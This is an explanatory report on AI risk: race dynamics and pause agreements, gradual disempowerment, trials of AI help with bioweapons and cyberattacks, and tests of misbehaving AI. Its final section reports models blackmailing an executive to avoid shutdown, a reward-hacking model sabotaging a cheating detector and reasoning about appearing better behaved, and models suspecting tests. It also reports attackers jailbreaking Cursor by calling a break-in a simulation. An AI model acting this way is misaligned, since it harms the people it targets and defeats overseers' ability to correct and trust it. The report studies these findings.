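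Wealthy people do not always get the policies they want. In September 2026, the heads of OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Musk's AI company endorsed Amodei's call for a slowdown within 48 hours of his making it. President Trump soon called fear of AI a "hoax", according to The New Indian Express' *Who gets to set AI's speed?*. This offers limited reassurance about the industry's political power, because Trump rejected limits on a rich industry, and a government controlled by that industry might have done the same.

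### Gradual disempowerment

In *Gradual Disempowerment* (2025), Jan Kulveit and colleagues extend the point about bargaining power from the economy to culture and the state. They argue that all three serve people fairly well partly because they need people to function. Many separate decisions to use AI, each of which seems sensible, could remove that need without a coup or an AI rebellion.

Companies pay wages because they need workers, and they make what workers want to buy. If AI did the work more cheaply, wages would shrink, and companies would increasingly produce for whoever owned the AI or for other automated companies. Culture has always depended on people to write the stories, news and arguments that spread. If AI produced most of these and also chose what people saw, ideas could spread because they held attention, even if they made people's lives worse. States need taxpayers, soldiers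 and officials. A government that lived on taxes from AI companies and used AI to run its offices and police would have much less reason to keep its citizens content. Some oil-rich monarchies are a rough precedent, because they can pay their bills without taxing most of their people and give them little say in government.

A loss in one area could worsen losses in the others. AI companies could spend their profits on lobbying and on media that praise AI government, and the resulting laws could help them replace still more workers. People might see this and still find it hard to stop, because a company that insisted on human managers could lose customers to one that did not.

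One objection is that people could protect themselves if everyone had a loyal and very capable AI adviser, which could warn them that they were losing influence and help them organise. But good advice does not by itself give people bargaining power, just as even the best lawyer can do little for a client who has no rights and nothing to offer.

A stronger objection is that people can have influence without working. Pensioners have it because the law protects their votes and savings, and a share in AI companies' profits might give everyone else influence too. But pensioners live among workers, who have a reason to respect pensions because they expect to retire one day. If nobody's work mattered, the protection would depend on a state that no longer needed the people it was protecting. Public ownership and strong legal rights are therefore more likely to last if people secure them while governments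 and employers still need their work.

The argument is also hard to test, because it includes no timeline for when people would lose their influence, and a fall in wages or trust could have other causes. Kulveit and colleagues want researchers to develop measures of human influence, which would at least show whether it was falling.

### The November dispute over handing decisions to AI

In November 2026, AI leaders argued in public about how much control people should hand over to AI. Altman said that offering a cure for cancer in exchange for people's agency and control was "a terrible sales pitch". On November 22, Alexandr Wang, Meta's chief AI officer, wrote that people should not accept a "handover" of society to AI. Three days later, Axios reported that some Anthropic employees believed humanity would, and in many cases should, let superintelligent AI make decisions for it.

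In a reply reproduced in NDTV Profit's *Dario Amodei Calls 'Human Free Will' Claims About AI 'Absurd'*, Amodei called it "absurd" to suggest that he wanted people to surrender their free will. He wrote that supporters of autocracy have always promised faster and better decisions, and that even if they were right, it would not justify giving up self-government. He thought the same argument ruled out government by AI, but he was happy for AI to do jobs such as driving a car or designing a cancer drug.

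Amodei's critics could point to some of his earlier remarks. The Straits Times' *Anthropic chief denies wanting humans to ‘surrender’ free will to AI* reports that in February he said people would want to turn "life-critical, safety-critical cases" over to AI. In late 2024 he predicted that AI systems would be leaders and give orders to humans. The first remark fits his distinction if he meant tasks such as surgery. The second was a prediction, which doesn't mean he wanted it to happen. Amodei also complained, fairly, that some of his rivals insist AI should be "just a tool" but do nothing different in their products.

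The distinction between governing and doing a job is clear in a vote on whether to let AI rule, but much less clear in the cases Kulveit and colleagues describe, where nobody holds such a vote. A ministry might use AI to check benefit claims, then to draft the rules for them, and then to advise the minister on the budget. Each of these is a job, but together they are a large part of governing. The distinction depends on whether officials could still reject the system's advice and do the work themselves, which they probably could not if the ministry had dismissed its experts years earlier.

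### Why rivals accept risks they dislike

Fear of a competitor can push people to build a system they think is too dangerous. Coxon and Marks described this fear at Anthropic. Joe Benton, who had left a safety team at the company, wrote in September 2026 that many safety researchers felt their companies were "trapped in a race", according to the Associated Press's *Anthropic CEO Dario Amodei Says AI Industry Needs to Slow Down* (2026).

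To see how the trap works, suppose two companies are racing to build AGI. Coming first is worth 100 to either company, and coming second is worth nothing. Each can be careful or cut its safety work to go faster. If they make the same choice, each has an even chance of winning. If only one cuts safety work, it wins 80% of the time. A careful winner builds a safe system, but a winner that cut safety work has a 10% chance of causing a catastrophe, in which case it gets no prize and each company loses 100.

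If both are careful, each can expect 50. If only one cuts, it wins safely 72% of the time and causes a catastrophe 8% of the time, so it can expect 72 − 8 = 64. Its careful rival wins 20% of the time but faces the same risk of catastrophe, so it can expect 20 − 8 = 12. If both cut, each wins safely 45% of the time and a catastrophe happens 10% of the time, so each can expect 45 − 10 = 35.

Each company therefore does better by cutting safety, whatever the other does. It gets 64 instead of 50 against a careful rival, and 35 instead of 12 against a reckless one. Both cut, and both end up with 35 when they could have had 50. The result changes if a catastrophe would cost them more:

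| Cost of catastrophe to each company | Both careful | Cutting against a careful rival | Being careful against a rival that cuts | Both cut | Likely result |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 100 | 50 | 64 | 12 | 35 | Both cut |
| 500 | 50 | 32 | −20 | −5 | Each does what it expects the other to do |
| 2,000 | 50 | −88 | −140 | −155 | Both are careful |

In *Are we Doomed to an AI Race?*, Roussel, Lauwaert and colleagues (2026) find the same patterns in a more detailed model of two states that can race to superintelligence or pause. They also find that when one state is well ahead, it may prefer to pause while the laggard cuts corners to overtake it.

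They also find that states are more willing to pause when the winner's advantage over the loser is smaller. In the example, suppose a catastrophe means a loss of 100 but second place is worth 60. Against a careful rival, a company can now expect 80 if it is careful too and only 76 if it is not. Leaders who describe AI as a contest with a single winner therefore make restraint harder. The New Indian Express applies this point to Trump's remark that "whoever wins AI, wins".

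The results of these models depend on assumptions about what governments and companies believe, which the models cannot verify. Roussel and colleagues assume that a state that races runs a 15% risk of catastrophe. They think fear of losing control is rising and a pause is becoming more realistic, though two of them belong to the Future of Life Institute, which campaigns for a pause.

Many people at AI companies say a catastrophe could kill everyone, which ought to put them in the bottom row of the table, where both sides are careful. They may race anyway partly because they trust themselves more than their rivals. If a company believes its own AI would be safe and its rival's would not, winning looks like a way to prevent the catastrophe. If two companies each believe this about the other, they will race harder the more they fear a catastrophe.

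### What an enforceable agreement changes

If a catastrophe costs 100, a promise to be careful is not enough, because either company can gain 14 by breaking it. If inspectors catch half of all cheating and the penalty is 50, cheating costs 25 on average. A company that cuts safety can then expect 39 against a careful rival and 10 against a reckless one, while a careful company can expect 50 and 12. Both companies are therefore careful, and nobody pays the penalty. A penalty of 30 would keep each company careful only as long as it trusted the other to be. If a catastrophe costs 500, a promise that both companies believe is enough.

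Competition appears to be influencing companies' own safety rules. *Why Silicon Valley can't slow down AI on its own* (80,000 Hours, 2026) reports that OpenAI changed its safety framework in 2025 so that it could relax its requirements if a competitor released a high-risk system without similar protections. In September 2026, Trump and six AI companies signed an accord on internal controls, audits and board oversight. The accord is voluntary (Mascellino, *Trump, Six AI Giants Sign 'Super Intelligence' Safety Accord*, 2026), so it is closer to a promise than to a rule enforced by penalties.

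Competition can also improve safety. Amodei calls this a "race to the top". He asks people who join Anthropic because of one of its safety practices to tell the companies they turned down, and he says those companies soon take an interest in the practice. OpenAI matched Anthropic's promise of access for outside evaluators, but Zvi Mowshowitz, in *On Dario’s Second Pacing the Frontier Essay*, says neither company has fully kept this promise. He also objects that Anthropic leads the race to the top by racing towards superintelligence, which encourages others to do the same.

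No court can fine a state for breaking an agreement, so each state has to discover cheating early enough to respond. Gan (2026), in *Agreements Have a Clock*, models a pause between a leading country and one that is six months behind. At the start, the follower would need 12 months of secret work to catch up, because it learns mostly by copying the leader and has less left to copy as it gets closer. But both countries keep adding computing power during the pause, so a secret project would go faster the later it began. Two years into the pause, the follower could catch up in less than six months.

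The shorter the warning time, the more the countries must spend on monitoring. In Gan's example, the agreement stops being worth the cost after about 19 months. Halving the cost of monitoring would extend the agreement to nearly 32 months, and doubling it would prevent any agreement. The AI Futures Project has proposed that the United States and China pause for five years, far longer than either figure. Gan's numbers are illustrations, not estimates, but they suggest that a long pause would also have to limit new computing power.

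Inspectors would need access to data centres as well. The New Indian Express points out that the 1963 treaty on nuclear tests did not cover underground explosions, because other countries could not reliably detect them from a distance. Satellites can count missiles, but a data centre training a new model looks the same from outside as one answering users' questions.

### Whether AI development can slow down

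In January 2026, Amodei thought this problem had no solution. If one company stopped, he wrote, others would build powerful AI nearly as fast, and if every company in the democracies stopped, authoritarian countries would carry on. He saw no way to enforce an agreement with those countries and thought a slight slowdown was the most that was possible. In July, Hassabis was more open to a coordinated slowdown and listed it among the possible tasks of his standards body, but he did not explain how it would bind companies outside the United States.

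By September, Amodei wanted companies to slow down. He thought an extra year or two could greatly reduce the danger if researchers used it to improve alignment. He still believed a pause in 2023 would have made little sense, because the models of the time were too weak for researchers to learn much about dangerous AI from them. He compared studying those models to experimenting on bacteria to understand human psychology.

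Self-improving AI and the Hugging Face break-in gave Amodei stronger reasons to slow down, but neither made China more likely to agree. He now proposes talks with China that would start with a ban on AI-assisted biological weapons and might eventually lead to a full pause. He would also keep chips from China and make it harder for Chinese companies to copy American models, which makes an agreement more difficult to reach. According to Alberto, in *The AI Industry Has Finally Discovered the Hardest Test*, China's Global Times described Amodei's proposal as an attempt to preserve American dominance and exclude China from AI governance.

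A slowdown may not need China's agreement, however. ChinaTalk's *If US AI slows down, what happens to Chinese AI?* estimates that Chinese companies are six or seven months behind American ones, and would be 13 or 14 months behind if they could not learn from the Americans. If American companies slowed down, Chinese companies would have less to copy and would probably slow down too. Limits on American companies' computing power would still shrink their lead, but probably not eliminate it. This weakens Amodei's January argument considerably, at least for a modest slowdown. It offers less support for a long pause, because Chinese companies would eventually catch up and have to rely on their own research.

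In November, Amodei wrote that pausing was still "both infeasible and undesirable", although he now wanted a legal speed limit. He argued that authoritarian states must not build powerful AI first, that the benefits are great, and that companies can build it safely. Only the first objection would disappear if every country paused. Mowshowitz wants Amodei to say plainly whether he would support a pause that bound everyone. David Krueger, one of Kulveit's co-authors, told The Indian Express in *The AI safety debate* that regulation was not enough and that the world needed an immediate, indefinite moratorium on frontier AI development.

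Others fear that a slowdown would strengthen the companies already ahead. Amodei wants the government to let American AI companies coordinate without breaking competition law. The American Conservative's *Dario Amodei’s AI Cartel* argues that this would create a cartel and that costly rules would crush new competitors. It also questions how independent the evaluators would be, since Anthropic is paying one of them, the consulting firm Accenture, $1 billion over five years. Karpf (2026), in *Who Should Pace the Frontier?*, agrees with Amodei that a commercial race is dangerous but does not want the company winning it to set the pace. Amodei says that laws would work better than voluntary agreements. Until governments pass them, a slowdown would depend on cooperation between a few already powerful companies.

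## Trials and tests of AI help with biological weapons and cyberattacks

The public can already use today's AI models, and a few users want to do harm. Researchers have measured how much the models would help them. For biological weapons, they have run trials to measure uplift, which is how much an AI system raises a person's chance of completing a harmful task compared with other available help. For cyberattacks, they have set AI agents to break into simulated company networks. The best models can now carry out much of a cyberattack alone. The biological evidence is weaker and harder to interpret, partly because tests with real biological weapons would be unethical.

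### Motive and ability

Amodei argues that killing on a huge scale takes both motive and ability, an idea from an essay the technologist Bill Joy wrote 25 years ago. He says the two seldom go together. Anyone able to make and release a plague probably has a doctorate in molecular biology, a promising career and a lot to lose, while a disturbed loner who wants to kill strangers usually lacks both the training and the discipline.

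There are exceptions. The mathematician Theodore Kaczynski, known as the Unabomber, evaded the FBI for nearly 20 years. Bruce Ivins, who researched defences against biological weapons, seems to have been behind the anthrax attacks of 2001. The cult Aum Shinrikyo killed 14 people with nerve gas on the Tokyo subway in 1995. None of them used a disease that spreads from person to person, and Amodei thinks using one was beyond even their abilities.

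He fears that AI will supply the missing ability. It could guide an ordinary person through weeks or months of work and help whenever something went wrong. The loner would gain a virologist's skills without the career and temperament that keep most virologists from misusing them. AI could also help experts who already wanted to kill do so on a larger scale.

In the longer term, Amodei also worries that AI far more capable than today's could speed up the creation of "mirror life", organisms built from mirror images of the molecules in natural ones. Natural organisms might be unable to digest mirror organisms, which could then spread unchecked and, in the worst case, destroy all other life. A group of scientists warned about mirror life in 2024 and thought mirror bacteria might be possible within one to a few decades.

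### The laboratory trial with 153 novices

The largest published laboratory trial of AI help for novices took place in Cambridge, Massachusetts, in the summer of 2025. Hong, Kleinman and colleagues (2026), in *Measuring Mid-2025 LLM-Assistance on Novice Performance in Biology*, recruited 153 people, mostly undergraduates, with at most two weeks of hands-on experience in the main techniques. They randomly assigned 77 to use the internet and the leading models from Anthropic, Google DeepMind and OpenAI, without the classifiers that normally block dangerous answers. The other 76 could use the internet but not AI.

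Over eight weeks, participants had 39 sessions of four hours each in a real laboratory. They received goals but no instructions, and had to choose their materials from a list that included irrelevant ones. The three main tasks were to grow human cells, assemble pieces of DNA and produce a type of virus that doctors use to deliver gene therapies. Together these tasks stood in for building a virus from its genetic sequence. The staff who judged the results did not know which group each sample came from.

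Four people with AI completed all three tasks (5.2%), as did five people without it (6.6%). AI users did somewhat better on most individual tasks. For example, 68.8% of them succeeded in growing cells, compared with 55.3% of the others. If AI made no difference, a gap at least that large would occur by chance about 6% of the time. AI users also succeeded in growing cells about six days sooner. For 21 of the 22 steps that Hong and colleagues tracked, AI users were more likely than the others to reach that step.

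The trial could easily have missed a moderate effect because so few participants completed the tasks. Hong and colleagues had planned for success rates of about 19% without AI and 40% with it. At the rates they saw, they had only a 36% chance of detecting a doubling in the odds of success. In a later, unplanned analysis that pooled the tasks, they estimated that AI made success on a typical task about 1.4 times as likely, with a plausible range from 0.74 (AI was a hindrance) to 2.62. The trial is therefore good evidence that mid-2025 models did not give novices the skills of virologists, but it could not rule out that they gave some help.

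The participants' experiences suggest why the models helped so little. Both groups rated YouTube as more useful than any single AI model, perhaps because handling living cells is easier to learn by watching someone do it. In the DNA task, the models often recommended the wrong sequences and materials, and novices may not have known enough to notice. Participants who used AI more were no more likely to succeed at growing cells.

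A real attacker would face obstacles that the trial left out, such as obtaining materials, setting up a laboratory and combining all the steps. But an attacker could take longer than eight weeks and could now use much better models. Hong and colleagues warn against treating their results as an estimate of the worst case.

### Anthropic's trials and judgements

Anthropic has reported larger effects. Amodei wrote that the company's measurements from mid-2025 showed AI "perhaps doubling or tripling the likelihood of success" in several relevant areas. Future of Life Institute's *Human uplift trials* (2025) describes one of the company's trials from that period. Groups of eight to ten people had up to two days to write a plan for acquiring a biological weapon. One group had only basic internet resources, and another also had Claude with its safeguards removed. The consulting firm Deloitte graded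 the plans. If Amodei's figure comes from trials like this one, "success" means writing a better plan, which is much easier than succeeding in a laboratory.

Anthropic has since tested people with more training. In a trial it reported in April 2026, biologists with doctorates but no background in weapons had 16 hours to write instructions for making a virus that is difficult to produce. Graders looked for 18 possible errors, any one of which would have ruined the procedure. The 12 biologists who used Claude Mythos Preview made 4.3 errors on average, compared with 6.6 for the ten who used an earlier model, Claude Opus 4.6. They also did significantly better than six people with only the internet. Mythos Preview alone averaged 4.0 errors, so the biologists seem to have added little.

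None of the biologists wrote a complete set of instructions, and Anthropic notes that even perfect instructions would be hard to carry out. In a separate trial, ten biologists used the model to plan a biological catastrophe, and graders judged that no plan was both likely to work and greatly improved by the model. The model tended to overcomplicate plans and to elaborate on users' bad ideas without challenging them. More than a dozen experts also tried the model. Their median verdict was that it saved an expert meaningful time, and none rated its advice as comparable to a world-leading specialist's.

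Anthropic compares such results with two capability thresholds. A model reaches the lower one, CB-1, if it can significantly help someone with a basic technical education, such as a science degree, make and use a known chemical or biological weapon that could cause a catastrophe. The higher one, CB-2, concerns new weapons that could do far more damage than COVID-19. In April the company found it hard to tell whether Mythos Preview had reached the lower threshold, so it applied the safeguards for that threshold.

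By June Anthropic was treating Claude Mythos 5 as having reached CB-1. It judged that the model had not reached CB-2, but called this "a much less clear judgment" than before and thought that, without safeguards, the model could significantly help well-resourced attackers. It reached the same conclusions about Mythos 5.1 in September and Mythos 5.2 in November.

Anthropic changed the higher threshold, CB-2, during this period. Under the April wording, a model reached the threshold if it could "significantly help" capable groups, and Anthropic conceded that, read literally, this already covered many models. Anthropic's *Risk Report* (2026) lists an updated definition in August. By September, Anthropic was describing CB-2 as the point at which a model can replace the rare experts needed to develop a new weapon. The company had already been applying a similar standard in April, so the change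 was less of a retreat than it looks. Under the new definition, however, a model can give dangerous people a great deal of help and still fall below the threshold.

*Fable and Mythos 5.2*, by Zvi Mowshowitz, quotes the results of exercises the company gave to teams using Mythos 5.2, including one on bacteriophages, which are viruses that infect bacteria. Graders estimated that the teams would have needed 15 working days to produce the same reports without the model, up from 8.4 days for Claude Opus 5.5. But the model's judgement about which ideas would work is still poor, and no report has ever scored above 3 out of 10 for feasibility.

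Mowshowitz agrees that Mythos 5.2 falls short of the higher threshold, but he wants Anthropic to state what result would have crossed it. He also doubts that these methods would predict a sudden jump in ability. MCNAIR's *Review of the CB risk determination*, an outside assessment of the evidence on Mythos 5.1, notes that Anthropic depends on tests that take a lot of human work. This is a growing problem because Anthropic now releases a new top model every two or three months.

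### How both findings can be right

Hong and colleagues found no significant benefit from AI in their laboratory trial, yet within a year Anthropic was treating its models as able to help people make known weapons. The two are compatible, mainly because the models had changed. Trial participants started with models such as Claude Opus 4 and OpenAI's o3. The Western Journal's *Anthropic Says It Stopped Foreign 'Bad Actors' from Using Claude AI* (2026) quotes Anthropic's view that its 2025 models were "well below the threshold" for giving sophisticated users meaningful help with dangerous research. Anthropic says it can no longer give that assurance about its current models.

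The people and the tasks were also different. A trained biologist already knows how to keep cells alive and can spot some of a model's mistakes, so good written advice helps a biologist more than a novice. The laboratory trial did not rule out a moderate benefit even for novices. Its plausible range includes the doubling that Amodei reported, but not the tripling.

Finally, Anthropic was deciding whether to add safeguards, while the researchers were testing for an effect. Scientists report an effect only when the evidence for it is strong. A company should add safeguards on weaker evidence, because an unnecessary safeguard costs some money and inconveniences some biologists, while a missing one could contribute to a massacre. Anthropic's judgement would still be more convincing if someone repeated the laboratory trial with 2026 models.

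### How many people would try

Uplift trials estimate how likely an attempt is to succeed, but the danger also depends on how many people make one. The expected number of successful attacks is the number of attempts multiplied by the success rate. As an invented example, suppose that ten people in a decade make a serious attempt to release a deadly disease and that each has a 1% chance of succeeding. The expected number of successful attacks is then 10 × 0.01 = 0.1 per decade, or one per century. The table extends this example to cases where AI doubles the success rate, multiplies the attempts by ten, or does both.

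| Attempts per decade | Success rate | Expected attacks per decade | Chance of at least one attack |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | 1% | 0.1 | 10% |
| 10 | 2% | 0.2 | 18% |
| 100 | 1% | 1 | 63% |
| 100 | 2% | 2 | 87% |

In this example, the extra attempts matter far more than the uplift. AI could encourage more attempts by making the project look feasible to people who would otherwise never have considered it. These newcomers would probably be less capable than the original ten. But if 90 of them tried, each with a 0.1% chance of success, they would add 0.09 expected attacks and nearly double the total.

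Nobody knows how many people will try. Amodei thinks the best objection to his argument is that the number may stay very low. An attacker might catch the disease, could not easily choose the victims, and would need months of patience, which most violent loners lack. Biological weapons also don't fit the military fantasies that attract many of them. Amodei would bet against an attack happening immediately once many people are able to carry one out. But he points out that ideological terrorists, such as the September 11 hijackers, will spend a long time preparing an attack, and that even if very few people have the motive, only one attack has to succeed.

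Anthropic's *Detecting and countering misuse of AI* (2026) offers a little evidence from operations the company disrupted between December 2025 and August 2026. They include five cases of potentially dangerous biological research, according to The Free Press Journal's *Anthropic Says It Blocked State-Linked Scientists From Using Claude For Bioweapons Research*. In one, a scientist asked for help with a grant application for research that would make the mosquito-borne chikungunya virus more harmful. The plan involved a military institute. Anthropic suspected that the people in all five cases had links to the government or military of a country where it bans its products, or had hidden who and where they were. It banned their accounts but said it was not accusing them of intending harm and that some of the work might have been legitimate vaccine or treatment research.

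These suspects were trained scientists, whereas Amodei's argument concerns angry loners. That fits the finding that current models help experts more than novices. But Anthropic can count only the people it detects, and its safeguards have had gaps. The Next Web's *Anthropic ran 133 million contractor chats with its bioweapon filters off* reports that the filters did not cover conversations with Anthropic's contractors from May 2025 to April 2026. The company found no evidence of misuse, according to Webull.

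### Practical skill and DNA orders

Sceptics used to say that AI added nothing to what people could already find on Google. The laboratory trial tested this directly, because both groups had internet access, and for novices in mid-2025 the sceptics were nearly right. A better version of the objection is that making a virus depends on practical skill, which people learn at the bench rather than from text.

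In *Contemporary Foundation AI Models Increase Biological Weapons Risk*, published by the RAND research institute, Brent and McKelvey (2025) think that safety assessments rely too heavily on this barrier. They cite a Norwegian ultranationalist who carried out complicated chemical syntheses to build a bomb. The case shows that a determined individual can acquire surprising practical skills. But making explosives does not involve growing or handling living cells and viruses, and one success does not show how many others tried and failed. The laboratory trial is better evidence about that kind of biological work, and nearly everyone in it failed with or without AI. The barrier may weaken as AI models gain more control over laboratory equipment.

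Society could also stop attackers from buying what they need. Companies that make DNA to order can check whether a customer has asked for part of a dangerous pathogen, but Amodei wrote in January 2026 that no US federal law required them to. He cites an MIT study in which 36 of 38 suppliers filled an order containing the sequence of the 1918 influenza virus. Screening would be useful if suppliers did it properly. When Anthropic tested Mythos Preview, the model could not reliably design DNA that both passed such checks and worked. Amodei thinks society needs both screening and safeguards on AI. In the calculation above, screening lowers the success rate of every attempt, including those that don't involve AI.

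### Attacks on simulated networks

Researchers can test cyberattacks much more realistically, because a simulated computer network runs much of the same software as a real one and nobody gets hurt if an attacker takes it over. The UK AI Security Institute (AISI), a government body that tests frontier models, builds such networks, called cyber ranges.

*Our evaluation of Claude Mythos Preview's cyber capabilities*, published by AISI in April 2026, describes a simulated 32-step attack on a company network, from initial reconnaissance to full takeover. AISI estimated that a human expert would need 20 hours to complete it. Mythos Preview was the first model to finish, succeeding in 3 of 10 attempts, and completed 22 steps on average. The next best model, Claude Opus 4.6, averaged 16. The network had deliberate weaknesses and no defenders, and the model was not penalized for setting off alarms.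 AISI concluded that the model could attack small, poorly defended networks once it had gained access, but AISI could not tell whether it would succeed against well-defended ones.

*Claude Mythos Solves 32-Step AISI Hack In 6 Of 10 Attempts* reports that a newer version of Mythos Preview soon finished the same range in 6 of 10 attempts, and that in 3 of 10 attempts it took over a simulated industrial control system, which no model had done before. The Decoder's *GPT-5.5 matches Claude Mythos in cyber attack tests* reports that AISI sees these skills as a by-product of general improvements in programming and working independently. If AISI is right, companies can't easily make a model better at programming without also improving its ability to hack.

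AISI then spent five months building Zero Energy, a harder range with modern protections and no planted way in. It expected no model released in 2026 to get through, according to Engadget's *OpenAI's GPT-6.2 Astra cracks UK's hardest cybersecurity test in five hours*. On December 1 it announced that two had. GPT-6.2 Astra succeeded in all 12 of its runs, and GPT-6 Astra in all 11 that it completed. The older GPT-5.6 Sol failed every time. Researchers gave the models only a goal. The two Astra models formed theories about the network's defences, designed experiments to test them and built their own tools, which AISI had not seen in earlier ranges. Help Net Security's *AI models crack AISI's hardened cyber range* (2026) reports that a typical GPT-6.2 Astra run took 15.4 hours and cost $168.

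Several conditions made the test easier than a real attack:

- AISI had switched off the models' safeguards against misuse.
- The network had automatic protection on its computers, but no security team watching for intruders or responding to them.
- One important Windows security feature was off because it didn't work well in the simulation, and the software lacked the latest security updates.
- The network was small and had no cloud services or real users.
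- A setup error let the models reach internal systems without breaking in from outside first, although they still had no passwords.

The setup error matters most because it meant that the test measured what a model can do after an intruder has gained a foothold, but not how well the model could gain one. GPT-5.6 Sol's failures suggest that the range was still difficult. The models also had no internet access or human help, and AISI thinks that a bigger budget or a person steering them could improve the results.

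In *Assessing GPT-6 Astra*, the security company Irregular tested the model on real software and hardware. GPT-6 Astra solved 39% of the challenges rated hard, up from 17% for GPT-5.6 Sol, but neither model solved any rated "elite", the highest level. Together, the two tests suggest that the best models can defeat many ordinary defences, but not the strongest.

Britain's National Cyber Security Centre drew a similar conclusion. Its deputy technology chief, Peter Haigh, called the Zero Energy result a significant step up, but said it did not prove that AI could reliably break into any hardened organisation or evade a capable security team. The centre advised organisations to review any cyber risk assessment made in 2025 or earlier. In February, AISI had estimated that the length of cyber task that frontier models could reliably complete was doubling every 4.7 months, and newer models soon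 beat that trend, according to Help Net Security's *AI cyber capability is speeding past earlier projections*.

### How criminals and states already use AI

People have used AI in real attacks since at least 2025, and the AI's share of the work has grown. That July, Ukraine's cyber response team reported malicious software called LameHug, which experts attribute to the Russian hacking group APT28. LameHug contained instructions in ordinary language, which it sent to a Chinese AI model that anyone can download. The model turned them into commands for the victim's computer. Security software scanning the program for malicious code would have found little. In Infosecurity Magazine's *MITRE*, a researcher at MITRE, an American non-profit, called the operation "fairly primitive" because people had scripted everything important and the model did only low-level work. Later that year, Google found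 malware that used AI to adapt to its surroundings during an attack, according to ITPro's *OpenAI turns to red teamers to prevent malicious ChatGPT use*.

By 2026, attackers were giving more of the work to AI agents. Mediasat's *Anthropic launches Claude Fable 5.2 and Claude Mythos 5.2 AI models* (2026) reports that in August, hackers told the programming agent Cursor that a break-in was only a simulation and used it to attack seven companies. In September, Anthropic said it had stopped a suspected Russia-linked espionage campaign against Ukraine that used Claude, Vicens and Baptista (2026) reported in *Anthropic disrupts bioweapons research efforts, Russian hacking, Chinese Claude misuse*. Anthropic also found suspected Chinese and Iranian government-aligned groups misusing its models. Amodei's argument about motive and ability is already coming true for cyberattacks. Ortutay's *Anthropic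 says it blocked misuse of its AI* (2026) reports the company's view that elaborate attacks no longer require sophisticated skills and that one person can now pose a threat that would have been impossible a year earlier.

In all of these cases, people chose the targets. AI agents have also broken into systems that nobody told them to attack, which is a problem of misalignment rather than misuse.

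OpenAI's *Path to Astra* reports that GPT-6 Astra refused 91.5% of the requests in a test that used tricks to get around safeguards, like the one in the Cursor case, up from 59% for GPT-5.6 Sol. But if an attacker made ten independent attempts, each with an 8.5% chance of success, the chance that at least one would work is about 59%. Companies therefore also monitor accounts and restrict those that look suspicious. None of these safeguards works once somebody has downloaded a model and can run it privately. British officials think that downloadable models may match Astra's cyber skills in 2027, according to Fakti.bg's *OpenAI model solves Britain's toughest cyber test*.

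### How the two dangers compare

| | Biological attack | Cyberattack |
|---|---|---|
| Deaths | Possibly millions | Usually none, though an attack on a hospital or power grid could kill |
| Speed | Weeks or months of preparation, after which a disease spreads by itself | Hours, in AISI's December test |
| Defence | Slow: people must detect the disease, then make and distribute vaccines or treatments | Easier: owners can repair software, restore data and disconnect machines |
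| Evidence that AI helps | Modest for novices in 2025, stronger for experts in 2026, mostly from written exercises | Strong, from realistic tests and real attacks |

Expected deaths depend on how many people an attack would kill as well as how likely it is. A 1-in-1,000 chance each year of an attack that kills ten million people means 10,000 expected deaths a year, and cyberattacks seem unlikely to kill as many. Amodei has some hope for vaccines, better protective equipment and devices that clean the air, but expects a disease to do much of its damage before people could respond. Prevention therefore matters more for biological attacks than for cyberattacks.

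AI can also strengthen cyber defences, because a model that can find flaws for attackers can find them for the software's owner first. Mozilla has used successive Claude models to look for flaws in its Firefox browser. One of its engineers, Brian Grinstead, says in Help Net Security's *Claude Mythos 5.2 arrives with stronger bug hunting and less sandbox-breaking behavior* (2026) that each round left fewer and subtler flaws to find. Yet Mythos 5.2 roughly doubled the previous model's discovery figures. Software that one model has checked may therefore not be safe from the next, so defenders need access to new models before attackers do. They also need to install the fixes, which the National Cyber Security Centre now advises organisations to do within hours.

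## Misbehaving AI systems in tests and in the world

Researchers cannot stage a takeover by a superintelligence, so they study how current models behave when a rule or a person obstructs a goal. Some of the evidence comes from experiments designed to elicit misbehaviour. Since the summer of 2026, more evidence has come from accidents during developers' tests, in which AI agents attacked or deceived real organisations.

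### The blackmail experiments

In *Agentic Misalignment* (2025), Aengus Lynch and colleagues, working with Anthropic, tested 16 models. They put each model in charge of email at a fictional company and gave it a goal, such as promoting American industry. The emails revealed that an executive was having an affair and planned to shut the model down that afternoon and replace it with one that had different aims. Claude Opus 4 and Google's Gemini 2.5 Flash used the affair to blackmail the executive in 96% of runs, OpenAI's GPT-4.1 and xAI's Grok 3 Beta in 80%, and the Chinese model DeepSeek-R1 in 79%.

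Nobody had suggested blackmail to the models, and some wrote that it was unethical before doing it. The blackmail almost disappeared when the researchers removed both the planned shutdown and the conflict over goals. Ordering the models not to use people's private lives as leverage reduced the blackmail but did not end it.

Critics say such tests entrap the model. The researchers wrote a story with a threat, a secret and very few other ways out, and a language model trained on fiction may have continued it in the obvious way. Lynch and colleagues conceded that the scenario was contrived and said they knew of no such behaviour in real use. Amodei answers that ordinary training may contain similar traps, which developers will recognise only afterwards. That is a fair defence of the experiment as a way to find weaknesses, and the experiment did find one in models from rival companies. But the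 96% blackmail rate comes from one story, so it cannot predict how often an AI office assistant would blackmail someone.

### How cheating spread to other misconduct

A later experiment came closer to the traps Amodei has in mind. In *Natural Emergent Misalignment from Reward Hacking in Production RL* (2025), Monte MacDiarmid and colleagues at Anthropic studied reward hacking, which means earning a high score without doing the task properly. They gave a model documents describing ways to cheat at programming exercises, then trained it on real exercises from Claude's training in which those tricks worked.

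The model learned to cheat, as the researchers expected. At about the same point, it began to misbehave in other ways that nobody had trained it to. When they asked it to work on a tool for detecting cheating, it tried to sabotage the tool in 12% of runs. When they asked about its goals, half of its answers included reasoning about how to appear better behaved than it was. Further training on ordinary conversations improved its behaviour in conversation, but it still misbehaved when working as an agent.

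The most effective remedy was to tell the model during training that cheating was acceptable. It still cheated nearly all the time, but its other misconduct fell by 75% to 90%. Amodei thinks this is because a model that cheats against orders comes to see itself as a bad character and acts like one. This fits his theory that training selects among humanlike personas.

The entrapment complaint is weaker here because the exercises were real, and developers do overlook ways to cheat. MacDiarmid and colleagues did make cheating more likely, though, by supplying the tricks and choosing exercises vulnerable to them.

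### When a model suspects a test

Training can make a model misbehave much less in tests. In *Stress Testing Deliberative Alignment for Anti-Scheming Training* (2025), Bronson Schoen and colleagues from OpenAI and the AI safety organisation Apollo Research taught two OpenAI models to reason about a written rule against covert actions, such as secretly breaking rules or hiding information from people. Across 26 tests, the rate of covert actions fell from 13% to 0.4% in o3 and from 8.7% to 0.3% in o4-mini.

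However, the trained models wrote more often that they might be in a test. Schoen and colleagues found that this suspicion made covert actions less common, so they could not rule out that it explained part of the improvement.

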